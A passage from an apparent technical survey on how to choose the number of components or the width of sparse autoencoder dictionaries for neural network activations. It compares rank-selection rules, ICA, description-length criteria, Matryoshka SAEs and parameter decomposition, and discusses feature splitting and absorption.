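| 2, 4, 1, 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1, 3, 3, 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 0, 1, 6, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

In the 0, 6, 1, 1 mixture, parallel analysis found seven factors, exactly the number that can be detected. It lost points only because including one of them makes the estimate worse, so someone who wants to count factors would prefer its answer to bi-cross-validation's six. With three strong factors, it missed all three useful ones because of shadowing. In the 0, 1, 6, 1 mixture, it chose 12.8 factors on average, although only eight exist, so some were spurious.

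Bi-cross-validation chose ranks close to the best one here, but the matrices were large. Across all the data sets with mildly unequal noise, it found the exact best rank 75% of the time for the larger size of each matrix shape and 28% of the time for the smaller. It did worst on 100-by-20 matrices with six useful factors, where it chose 4.1 on average and had 37% extra error, while parallel analysis chose 5.0 and had 5%. Owen and Wang designed the test around the same goal as their method, so the method's success shows that it works as intended, not that it is the best rule for every purpose.

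### What happened on real data

The advantage of bi-cross-validation was less clear on real data. Owen and Wang applied it to a map of 15 chemical elements at 8,192 points on a meteorite. It chose four factors, while parallel analysis chose three. All four factors formed distinct patterns on the map, which supports choosing four, though the true number is unknown.

Owen and Wang judged each rule on gene-activity data from 16 tissues by whether it helped identify the same genes across tissues. Bi-cross-validation did about as well as one version of parallel analysis and slightly worse than another. They say they don't understand why it didn't do better, but suggest, among other possibilities, that the noise was correlated between genes or that the data contained few harmful factors.

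Owen and Perry found a different problem in gene activity from 133 kidney samples, with 44,928 measurements per sample. The error fell quickly over the first few components and then barely changed, with its minimum at k = 41. Simulated normal data of a similar shape did not produce such a flat curve. They infer that the samples contain many real sources of variation, because heavy-tailed noise alone would not help predict hidden entries. When the curve is flat, the exact minimum means little, and an analyst could defend a wide range of ranks.

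Activations probably resemble the kidney data more than the simulations, since they also have heavy tails and many sources of variation. With a million tokens, estimating another component adds very little error, so bi-cross-validation can keep a component for even a faint correlation between hidden and visible dimensions. The noise edge also excludes few components, for a similar reason.

None of these comparisons tests superposition, because the simulations by Owen and Perry and by Owen and Wang never have more components than dimensions. A high score in them is evidence that a rule chooses the rank for PCA well, but not that it would choose the width of an overcomplete dictionary well.

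| Rule | What it assumes | What it targets | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow | A clear break separates important components from the rest | No defined count | Finds breaks in structureless data; depends on the plotted range and the reader; can miss weak components behind strong ones |
| Parallel analysis | Noise is independent between columns and between tokens; each component affects many columns | Components stronger than chance | Misses weak components behind strong ones; keeps components that worsen the estimate, and sometimes spurious ones |
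| Noise edge | Noise is independent, with equal variance and no extreme tails | Detectable components | Fails when noise is unequal; keeps components with badly estimated directions; passes nearly everything when tokens are plentiful |
| Gavish-Donoho threshold | Same as the noise edge | Lowest reconstruction error | Discards rare features that are easy to detect; depends on the estimate of the noise |
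| Bi-cross-validation | Noise is independent between the hidden block and the rest; components spread over many tokens and dimensions | Lowest reconstruction error, given a suitable holdout | Ignores components in a single token or dimension; chooses too few in small matrices; its cutoff moves with the size of the holdout |

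## Choosing the width of an overcomplete dictionary

All five rules in the table above rely on the covariance matrix of the activations. Even if they could select more than d components, they couldn't set the width of an SAE, because features in superposition can be undetectable from that matrix.

### Three features the covariance can't show

Parallel analysis usually finds nothing in the earlier plane, where three equally common features have directions 120 degrees apart and each token activates exactly one. With directions (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2) and a strength of 1, the average activation is zero, and:

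- the first coordinate has variance (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2
- the second coordinate has variance (0 + 3/4 + 3/4)/3 = 1/2
- the covariance between them is (0 − √3/4 + √3/4)/3 = 0

The covariance matrix is half the identity, the same as for noise with variance 1/2 in every direction, so the other rules fail too. Both eigenvalues are 1/2, so the scree plot is flat and neither rises above a noise edge. Bi-cross-validation fails because a linear regression can't predict one coordinate from the other.

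No better rule based on the covariance could fix this, because different numbers of features can give the same matrix. Four equally common features at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) also give half the identity, and so does any larger number of equally spaced directions.

Higher moments do differ. The average cube of the first coordinate is 1/4 with three features, but 0 with four features or with normal noise. The average fourth power is 3/8 with three features, 1/2 with four and 3/4 for normal noise. But distinguishing m equally spaced directions from a continuous ring requires the m-th moment, and high moments are hard to estimate because a few extreme activations dominate them.

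Sparsity gives a more practical way to count. Suppose a dictionary has no offset and can use only one latent per token, with a nonnegative value. Three latents reconstruct every token exactly, while the best two leave a third of the variance unexplained. If the dictionary can use two latents at once, with either sign, two perpendicular latents are enough. The count of three therefore depends on an assumption about how many features are active together. Shi and colleagues accordingly treat width as a setting, distinct from the unknown number of features, and treat the learned directions as candidates that match real features only under further conditions.

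### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a classical method that uses higher moments. It first rescales the activations so that their covariance is the identity, which removes everything PCA could use, and then searches for the rotation that makes the values along each axis as unlike a normal distribution as possible. A direction that tracks a rare feature should stand out, because its values are near zero on most tokens and large on a few.

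Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied this to three language models with up to about 2 billion parameters. Their annotators found a usable label for 142 of 150 randomly chosen components and were highly confident in 127 of the labels.

The fitting procedure determined the number of components, though. Liu and Han start with as many components as dimensions and halve the number until the algorithm converges, stopping at a minimum of 16. For GPT-2 Small, the only possible counts are therefore 768, 384, 192, 96, 48 and 24.

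Convergence also depends on how the activations are scaled and how strict the convergence criterion is. With a million raw activations and the usual requirement that every component settle, the algorithm converged on 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Rescaling every activation to the same length raised this to 8, and requiring only 95% of the components to settle raised it to 10. The same layer can therefore get 768 components under one set of choices and half as many under another. Liu and Han describe the number of components as a diagnostic of how difficult the layer is to fit, which seems right.

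ICA in this form can't produce an overcomplete dictionary either, and would return at most two components for the three features in a plane. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, notes that classical ICA typically assumes as many sources as dimensions and needs extensions to handle more. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a low-compute first look at a layer before training an SAE.

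### Choosing the shortest description

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes a rule designed for overcomplete dictionaries. It applies the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. To send activations to someone who already has the dictionary, a sender must state which latents are active on each token and how strongly. A narrow dictionary needs many active latents per token, while a very wide one needs long labels to identify them, so the width that needs the fewest bits may lie in between.

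The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a tolerance for the error. This can be a limit on the reconstruction error, or on the language model's prediction loss when the reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train SAEs with various widths and sparsity levels, and keep those within the tolerance.
3. Round the latents' values more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance. This shows how many bits each value needs.
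4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded values, which is the average number of bits an ideal code would use for them, and add up the entropies.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can interpret each latent without knowing which others are active. Otherwise the shortest code might be a compressed file that nobody can read.

To see how the trade-off works, suppose an SAE has m latents, all used equally often and independently, with 64 active on an average token. Each latent is active with probability p = 64/m, and the cost of saying which ones are active is

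m · [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

At 8 bits per value, this gives:

| Width | Active latents | Bits to say which | Bits for values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 64 | 604 | 512 | 1,116 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 668 | 512 | 1,180 |
| 32,768 | 61 | 641 | 488 | 1,129 |
| 32,768 | 60 | 632 | 480 | 1,112 |

Doubling the width adds 64 bits, one for each active latent. Removing an active latent from the wider dictionary saves about 17 bits, 9 for its identity and 8 for its value. The wider dictionary therefore uses fewer bits overall only if it reaches the same error with about four fewer active latents.

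A wider dictionary can pass that test easily. According to the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, an SAE with 32,768 latents needs only about 36 active latents to match the error of one with 16,384 latents and 64 active. The wider dictionary would clearly be better under the description length rule, and even wider ones would be better still.

### What the rule found

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the rule on images of handwritten digits rather than on a language model. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same mean squared error on test images, 0.0150, and found that about 5 bits per active value were enough. The narrow SAEs, with many active latents, learned small fragments of digits. The widest learned latents that looked like whole digits from the data set. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that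 several digits could share.

The strokes are appealing, but nobody knows the true number of features in these images. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention earlier work on synthetic data in which entropy changed direction when the dictionary had the correct number of features. They also noticed that description length began to rise at about the width where dead latents became more common, but they did not test this systematically.

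For GPT-2 Small, they only estimated costs, using the simple upper bound

L0 · (B + log₂ m)

where B is the number of bits per value. A published SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, costs about 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value. Sending the 768 activation numbers directly costs 5,376 bits. At the other extreme is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, for which they report 13,993 bits. That figure looks like an arithmetic slip. It multiplies the two terms in the brackets, and adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still comes out shortest, though by much less, and it also has the advantage of being inexact, since it explains only 93% of the variance.

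The bound leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that this number is fixed and so becomes negligible over enough tokens, which holds only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data. A dictionary that memorizes a billion tokens, with one latent for each, needs only about 30 bits per token to identify the right latent. Sending its directions would take another 5,376 bits per token, but a rule that ignores those bits would choose this dictionary over any ordinary SAE. Testing on new tokens also exposes the memorization.

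### When a combined latent saves bits

Minimizing description length can also discourage some of the spurious latents that optimizing for sparsity encourages. In the earlier example, adding a latent for "French legal text" alongside those for "French" and "legal text" always lowers L0, but Ayonrinde and colleagues show that it lowers the description length only when the two features occur together often enough.

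Suppose each feature is present on 10% of tokens. The table counts only the bits for saying which latents are active.

| Share of French tokens that are legal text | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 50% | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The combined latent starts to shorten the description at about 25%. Adding it only when it does so is better than always adding it, but the decision then depends entirely on the text. In a collection full of French contracts, this rule would add the combined latent even if the model represented French and legal text separately, so a shorter description of the activations doesn't prove that the model uses the same components.

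### Choosing the size of a block

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to choosing a different kind of size. It groups latents into blocks that each span several directions, and lets a few blocks be active at once. A block can represent a feature with more than one dimension. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, an ordinary SAE splits the orientation of a curve among many latents, each responding to a narrow range of angles, while a single block covers the full circle.

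Reconstruction quality can't be used to choose the block size, because it improves with the number of blocks, the number active and the size of each. Fel and colleagues therefore counted the bits needed to describe activations of the image model DINOv3. Their total has four parts: the bits for which blocks are active, the bits for the values inside them, the bits for the remaining error, and each token's share of the bits for the dictionary.

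Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. With 32,768 latents of which exactly 64 are active, identifying the active ones takes about 664 bits. If the same latents form 8,192 blocks of four, with 16 blocks active, identifying the active blocks takes about 164 bits. But larger blocks may transmit values that a token doesn't need.

Fel and colleagues found that the description was shortest with two to four directions per block, at every width and sparsity level they tested. When they allowed up to 16 directions, the average block still effectively used only about three. The two measurements support each other, but they concern the size of a feature rather than the number of features. Fel and colleagues set the number of blocks themselves.

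### What the tolerance leaves open

The description length rule replaces a choice of width with a choice of tolerance, which is easier to justify if the dictionary has a definite use. Fel and colleagues set their tolerance by rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and checking how well simple classifiers still worked on them. Image classification and segmentation were essentially unaffected until the rounded activations explained only about 80% of the original variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. One layer therefore has at least two defensible tolerances, and an analyst who doesn't know what the dictionary will be used for has no obvious way to choose between them.

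A dictionary can also omit rare features and still meet a tolerance for average error. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens. Leaving it out increases the average error by only 0.001% of the variance. Encoding its latent takes about 0.002 bits per token, so the rule saves bits by dropping it, as long as the total error stays within the tolerance. An auditor could set a separate tolerance for the text that matters most, but would have to know in advance which text that is.

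The number of tokens also matters if we count the bits needed to store the dictionary. Going from 16,384 to 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions, at 8 bits per number, adds about 100 million bits. That is 101 bits per token for a million tokens, more than the 64 extra bits in the earlier example, but only 0.1 bits per token for a billion.

Finally, the rule can only be used to choose among SAEs that are already trained. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that training many of them can take a lot of compute and suggest adding entropy to the training loss instead.

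An analyst with a specific task can compare widths by their scores on it instead of by bits, as Hatua and colleagues did in their unlearning experiments. They also measured the overlap between the latents active on the author to forget and those active on the authors to keep, which might have been an easier way to choose a width. Among the 2,048 latents most specific to the author to forget, the overlap in GPT-2 Large fell from 0.90 to 0.47 as the width grew from about 4,000 to 64,000, while unlearning improved. In Llama 3.2 1B, unlearning also improved between 4,000 and 16,000 latents, but the overlap rose from 0.91 to 0.95. Over all live latents in the same model, the overlap fell from 0.94 to 0.34. A width chosen by overlap would therefore depend on which latents the analyst included. Hatua and colleagues leave automatic selection of the size for each model and task to future work.

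### Charging for every latent in use

Training a single, generously sized dictionary and penalizing each latent it uses would avoid the sweep over widths. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) and its follow-up, *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026), do this with a loss of three terms:

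reconstruction error + λ · (sum of all absolute code values) + (sum over latents of each latent's largest absolute value)

The middle term is the usual sparsity penalty, which applies every time a latent is active. The last term penalizes each latent once for being used at all, so a latent active on a thousand tokens adds no more to it than one active on a single token, if their largest values are equal. Latents that never reduce the error enough to offset this penalty drop to zero, and the number remaining is the width. The 2026 paper interprets this as Bayesian model selection, with the last term expressing a prior preference for fewer latents.

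On a standard set of small images, the method concentrated activity in a smaller part of the dictionary than an ordinary sparsity penalty did, and it reconstructed the images better at high sparsity. The 2026 paper also used it to compress the internal representations of vision-language models. Neither experiment tested whether the surviving latents match features in a model.

Researchers still have to choose the size of the penalty for each latent relative to the other terms. The result also depends on the amount of data, because a latent reduces the total error more as the number of tokens grows, while its penalty stays about the same. For a fixed sample, rare latents are the most likely to disappear, since they have few chances to reduce the error enough to offset their penalty.

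*SOSAE* (2025) describes a related method for autoencoders in general. A penalty pushes inactive units towards the end of the hidden layer, where the training procedure can remove them. The paper presents the remaining size as optimal, but it can be optimal only for that penalty and that data.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Another approach is to train several widths together. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains a series of smaller dictionaries, each made up of the first latents of the next. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The main part of the loss adds up five reconstruction errors:

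‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the first 2,048 latents, x̂₂ the first 6,144, and so on. The first group has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can on its own, which pushes it towards broad features, while later groups can add detail.

A Matryoshka SAE protects broad latents from absorption, in which a latent for female names, for example, stops activating on "Lily" because a narrower latent handles that name. In an ordinary SAE, this gap lowers the loss because one latent activates instead of two. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first group of latents must reconstruct the input without the later groups. If the "Lily" latent is in a later group, a gap in a broad latent in the first group increases that group's reconstruction error.

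Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with a known hierarchy of features. They gave an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE exactly as many latents as there were features. The ordinary SAE still absorbed broad features into narrow ones, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the hierarchy. An SAE can therefore learn the wrong features even when its width matches the true number of features.

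On Gemma-2-2B, they compared the Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary one of the same design, at an average of 40 active latents:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters of words | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

They also trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents in total. Most scores stayed the same or improved as the width grew, while other designs' scores often got worse. Choosing too large a width therefore does less harm with this design, which may be more useful than a rule for finding the right width. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train, and their reconstruction was slightly worse.

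The analyst still has to choose the largest width and the sizes of the groups inside it. The group boundaries matter because a broad latent has this protection only from narrower latents in later groups. Two latents that first appear in the same group can still divide a feature between them. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the inner sizes at random during training, but fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma.

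Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to reduce a Matryoshka SAE to its most useful latents. After each round of training, they scored the latents in the smallest nested dictionary by their estimated effect on the language model's next-token loss. They kept the smallest set of latents that made up 90% of the total score, then trained a new SAE that reused those latents' encoder directions. After seven rounds at a width of about 65,000, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections. Reusing these latents improved several benchmark scores.

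The figure of 197 depends on the 90% cutoff, which works much like a variance cutoff, so it should not be read as the number of important features in the layer. The scoring is also biased against rare latents. Each latent's score is the 99th percentile of its effect over the sampled tokens, so a latent active on fewer than 1% of them scores zero, however strong its effect on those tokens.

### Parameter decomposition

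Parameter decomposition splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the decomposition can be overcomplete.

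An earlier method required the analyst to specify how many components each input uses. Analysts normally wouldn't know that number for a real model, and a wrong value made good components hard to find. Bushnaq and colleagues instead supply plenty of subcomponents and train small networks to predict how important each one is on a given input, from 0 to 1. They then multiply each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1. One loss penalizes differences between the outputs of the weakened model and the original, and another penalizes importance above zero. Subcomponents that are unimportant on every input are surplus.

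Splitting a needed subcomponent into two halves doesn't help, because the model needs both and the importance penalty roughly doubles. Making a separate copy for each context doesn't work either, because the copies marked as unimportant would still be switched on at random strengths and distort the output. This distortion doesn't occur in an SAE, because its inactive latents are set to zero.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that surplus subcomponents stay unused. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, weakening some subcomponents at random and others in combinations chosen to do the most damage. They supplied 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained alive, and the model used an average of 205 per token. Each layer was given 9,728, but the number that remained alive ranged from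 848 in the second layer to 3,709 in the first.

They then repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across this eightfold range, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary, from 4,000 to 32,000.

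This is much better evidence of a stable count than any SAE width sweep described so far. But a stable count can still be wrong, and this one depends on several choices, including the definition of "alive". The figure of 9,972 includes every subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million, while the capacity test counts those that activate at least once in a million tokens. Switching between these definitions changes the count by more than a third, whereas an eightfold change in the number of subcomponents supplied hardly changes it.

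The penalties can matter even more. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network with 64 circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, each of which still sums to a rank-one matrix. Eight subcomponents, instead of 64, are therefore enough to satisfy the importance penalty alone. To encourage further splitting, the 2026 method adds a penalty for each use of a subcomponent, which increases with how often that subcomponent is used. They found that this worked well enough, but say they aren't confident that it is the best choice.

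The live subcomponents also describe the model imperfectly. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71, and using only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raises it to 2.94, about the level the model reached after 12% of its training. With enough optimization, an adversary can find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal changes the output drastically. A more faithful decomposition might need a different number of live subcomponents.

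Bushnaq and colleagues raise a broader problem with description length. Their method is meant to give short descriptions of the weights that each input uses, whereas SAEs are meant to give short descriptions of activations. The researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, but they know of no general way to measure that. Even with an agreed tolerance, different choices of what to describe could therefore give different counts for the same model.

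Other parameter decompositions still fix both numbers in advance. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes one weight matrix from each of three models, with an average of 32 active components for each matrix. It uses 24,576 components for GPT-2 Small, 32 times the model's 768 dimensions. It uses 36,864 for both Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, although Qwen's activations have nearly twice as many dimensions as Gemma's.

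## How features change as the dictionary grows

Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary track features that a smaller one missed, while others divide or recombine features that the smaller one already tracked. Researchers call the main patterns composition, splitting and absorption, and a sparsity penalty favors all three.

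### Composition, splitting and absorption

Composition produces combined latents, like the one for "French legal text" in the earlier example. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al.) illustrates this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" latent.

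| Latents for | Number of latents | Active per object | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

The last column assumes that the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and that each feature has strength 1, so their sum has length √2. The nine combined latents give the same reconstruction with a lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their values. But they take up more of the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if represented separately and 100 if combined, so a wide dictionary has more room for composition than a narrow one. Each combined latent is easy to interpret, but no single one represents blue across all shapes.

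Splitting affects features that form a hierarchy, in which a child feature never occurs without its parent. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a latent for punctuation marks, which a larger SAE replaces with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. An SAE with one latent for punctuation and another for commas would activate both on every comma. A single latent whose direction is the sum of those two can replace them. Once every kind of punctuation mark has such a latent, the general punctuation latent is redundant. Its direction is still part of each narrow latent's direction, but no single latent activates on all punctuation.

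Some feature splits do little harm. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with separate latents for tokens starting with "L" and "l". Both latents are easy to find, and together they cover the letter.

Absorption is a partial split in which the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs that fit it. Another SAE in the same set, with 16,000 latents, has a latent that seems to track words starting with S. It does not activate on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, with about a fifth of the main latent's alignment, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. Turning off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues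 removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, turning the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

### Why a gap lowers the penalty

As in the earlier "Lily" example, a gap in the broad latent means that one latent activates instead of two. The blog post *Looking for Feature Absorption Automatically* gives an example in which the words "Sam" and "short" activate a total of two latents instead of three, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

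Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data to confirm the effect. The data had four features with perpendicular directions, all of strength 1. One was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent fell silent on those inputs. The costs for this parent and child are:

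| Solution | Active latents per input | Sum of activations per input |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Absorption | 0.25 | 0.271 |

As in Bussmann and colleagues' synthetic data, absorption occurred even though the width matched the number of features.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same point, that sparsity favours combining latents, for two common ways of imposing it. A penalty on the sum of the activations favours one combined latent because its activation is smaller than the sum of the two it replaces, just as the diagonal of a rectangle is shorter than two adjacent sides together. In a TopK SAE, which limits each input to k active latents, combining two latents frees one of those k places to reconstruct something else.

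Jin and colleagues also propose a remedy, which penalizes each latent by the square root of the sum of its squared activations across a batch of tokens. For 100 inputs from the example above, the total penalty on the two latents is √25 + √5, or 7.24, when they are separate and √20 + √10, or 7.63, with absorption, so the preference reverses in favor of separate latents. The penalty is applied to latents with similar directions. In SAEs with 65,536 latents, it reduced splitting and absorption without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs reduced both further but reconstructed less well.

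*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that absorption can happen even when a child feature doesn't always occur with its parent, depending on the strength of the penalty. It also reports that using the same weights for the encoder and decoder removed absorption in toy models. That makes sense, because absorption requires a latent to respond to one direction and write another.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse effect, in which a broad latent replaces the narrow ones. They give each child a direction made up of the shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length α. When k children are active at once, a separate latent for each reproduces the activation exactly and costs λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. The parent latent alone costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. It is cheaper when

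λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² with two active children and 1.11α² with ten. With only one active child, no penalty is high enough. A strong penalty can therefore favour a broad "fruit" latent on a recipe that lists several fruits, but not a broad punctuation latent, since each token is only one kind of mark. The formula compares only these two extreme solutions. In 30 synthetic settings, the solution with the lower loss changed at a penalty within about 5% of the predicted value.

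### What happens in trained SAEs

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier for each first letter and found the latents that best matched it. They looked for tokens that the classifier got right but those latents missed. One of these tokens counts as absorbed if a single other latent, pointing partly in the letter's direction, has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the classifier got right.

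In feature absorption, a feature's main latent fails to activate on some tokens because a more specific latent represents the feature there instead. "A is for Absorption" reports this in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active. The paper describes its measure as an underestimate because it misses tokens on which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent activates only weakly.

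Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs. Absorption got worse for every design as the width rose from 4,000 to 16,000 and then 65,000 latents. It got only slightly worse for Matryoshka SAEs, which fits their much lower absorption rate in Bussmann and colleagues' comparison.

Karvonen and colleagues found that wider SAEs reconstructed activations better, and that a language model could predict more accurately when their latents would activate. But as width increased, most designs got worse at removing an unwanted association from a classifier, such as gender from one meant to detect profession. Turning off more latents in the wider SAEs did not eliminate the drop, so the concept was not merely spread over a few more latents. The study used the same amount of training data for every width, which may have put the widest SAEs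 at some disadvantage.

One reason for the trend is that a latent for a specific word has to exist before it can absorb anything. In Bussmann and colleagues' "Lily" example, from a small model trained on children's stories, the broad latent had no gap in an SAE with 300 latents. The gap appeared in an SAE with 1,000 latents, which had a separate latent for "Lily".

### Stitching dictionaries together

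Leask and colleagues developed a way to test whether a larger SAE's latents carry new information or rearrange what a smaller SAE already has. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, then added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the combined SAE adds it twice.

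Testing every combination would take too long, so latents were sorted by direction. A latent in the larger SAE is "novel" if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. This classification predicted the effect on the error fairly well. The cutoff for the Gemma SAEs was 0.4, so the proportion of novel latents depends partly on the cutoff chosen for each model.

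Doubling the SAE's width from 768 to 1,536 latents produced 657 latents with no close match in the smaller SAE. One of them tracks the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on tokens where this latent was active than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher. The smaller SAE was therefore missing information about the phrase, which the larger one still represented imperfectly.

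Leask and colleagues then converted each SAE in a series into the next larger one, from 768 latents up to 12,288. Adding the novel latents raised the average number of active latents. Swapping the remaining latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE lowered it, because the larger SAE represents the same information more sparsely. Both steps reduced the error on average. Some of the swapped-in latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they combine features the smaller SAE represents separately.

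To test whether latents are combinations of simpler ones, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

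The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein that the decomposition misses. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary whose size someone had to choose, so the parts it finds aren't necessarily basic either. Still, those parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of size 3,072, which is good evidence that large dictionaries partly recombine what small ones find.

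The small SAEs therefore miss features, while the large ones contain compositions of simpler features. Leask and colleagues conclude from this that the choice of width is subjective, and they advise trying several widths on the task at hand. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Their results show that none of the widths they tried gives a complete list of basic features, but they don't rule out that some other combination of width and sparsity could.

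### Why a parent and child cannot both stay

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, argues that more width can't solve the problem under the usual penalty. The analysis makes no assumption about how the model represents features. It asks which dictionaries can minimize

squared error + 2λ · (sum of activations)

when activations can't be negative and every direction has length 1. Dorrell gives each token the best possible code instead of the one an encoder would produce, so the results describe an ideal SAE.

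Take a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent, both with activation 1 on a text about labradors, and let θ be the angle between their directions. Now add a small amount ε of the "dog" direction to the "labrador" direction. The "labrador" latent then supplies part of the "dog" component, so the "dog" activation can fall to 1 − ε. The "labrador" activation rises to about 1 + ε cos θ, because its direction has to be rescaled to length 1. The reconstruction doesn't change, but the sum of activations falls by about

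ε(1 − cos θ)

This saving is positive unless the two directions are identical, so a small tilt always lowers the loss. Separate latents for a parent and child are therefore never even at a local optimum.

The tilt works because "dog" is active whenever "labrador" is, so there is always some "dog" activation to reduce. If the features were independent, "labrador" would sometimes occur without "dog". Cancelling the tilt on those tokens would require a negative "dog" activation, which the SAE doesn't allow. Independent sparse features can therefore keep their own latents.

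Dorrell's general condition covers both cases. For two latents, it uses the second latent's activations, shifted to have mean zero and scaled so that their lowest value is −1. At an optimum, −cos θ must lie within the range of these values while the first latent is off, where θ is the angle between the two latents' directions. When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always at its lowest value, so the range is the single point −1. Then cos θ must be 1, so the latents have the same direction. For independent sparse features, the range is wide enough to allow any angle.

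Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by making the latents mutually exclusive. Under absorption, for example, the latents become "labrador" and "dog, but not labrador".

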